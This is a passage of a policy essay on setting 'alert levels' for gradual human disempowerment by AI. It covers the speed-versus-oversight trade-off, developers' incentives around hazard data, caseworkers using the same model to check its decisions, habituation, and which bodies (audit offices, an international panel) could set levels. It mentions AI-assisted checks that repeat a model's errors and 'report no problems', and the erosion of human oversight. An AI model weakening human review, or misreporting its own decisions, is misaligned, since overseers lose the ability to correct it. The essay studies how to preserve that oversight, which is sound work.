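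Giving AI more influence could also bring benefits along with losses. Davidson argues that it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand decisions to AI that is wiser and less selfish than people, and *human empowerment in an ai society* makes the related point that the processes which reduce people's influence can also bring prosperity. If the agency's AI paid claims in two days instead of thirty, many claimants would gladly accept less human review. A single alert level would combine the gain in speed with the loss of oversight, and could hide either. Separate scores for the quality of decisions and for the ability to overrule them would let the public make that trade knowingly. They would also show when no trade was necessary, because regular blind checks can preserve oversight in a fast system.

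Those who hold the data often have an interest in what it shows. Gomez and colleagues find that AI developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them, so they argue for mandatory reporting. Sharma and colleagues' study was possible because Anthropic, which employs two of the four authors, had access to the conversations. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing unflattering results, but other companies don't have to do the same. Public agencies are an easier place to start, since a legislature can require them to release their figures. As with famine maps, missing data could itself count as a warning.

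Assessors may come to rely on AI too. If the caseworkers who check the agency's decisions use the same model that made them, they will tend to repeat its mistakes and report no problems. Using a different model would help, though models trained on similar data may share some errors. People must do part of the check without AI, and the agency must keep enough of them in practice. That would cost money every year, and an efficiency review would probably propose cutting it.

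The hardest objection to answer is that people get used to whatever alert level is in force. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments repeatedly turn to visible emergencies while slower losses continue. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further, arguing that because culture shapes what people want, they may never experience a cultural change as a loss, so public consultations and elections may not correct it. A fixed baseline would help by showing how far things had moved even after people stopped minding, but it couldn't settle whether they were wrong to stop minding. People have often changed their values for good reasons, so a scale shouldn't count every such change as a harm.

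### Who could declare a level?

AI companies know most about how people use their products, but if they set the alert level, they would be grading the effects of their own sales. Ministers would be grading systems they had chosen to buy. For government services, a national audit office looks like a better choice to set the level. Audit offices often have legal access to public agencies' records and report to the legislature, and they could correct a wrong level for one agency the following year. They would need staff who could test AI systems, and rules to stop ministers from editing the result.

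An international panel could set the thresholds in advance, as the IPCC's experts do, and let each country apply them. That would suit the uneven spread of AI that Jedlička expects. A single world level would fit few countries, as in the 2009 pandemic, and an average across agencies would hide the agencies where people could no longer overrule the AI.

In the economy, statistical offices could publish the share of income that goes to workers, and financial regulators could require banks to show that they can run without their AI systems for a set period. *I started with a workplace question*, an essay on dependence on AI at work, calls for indicators of how often AI shapes important decisions and how much influence people keep. Companies would probably have to collect this data themselves, under rules enforced by an outside body.

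No institution is an obvious candidate to set an alert level for culture. Media regulators could perhaps count how much popular content AI produces, but that wouldn't show whether the content had changed what people value. A government that graded its citizens' values would also threaten their influence, so independent researchers are probably a better choice, even though nobody would have to act on their findings.
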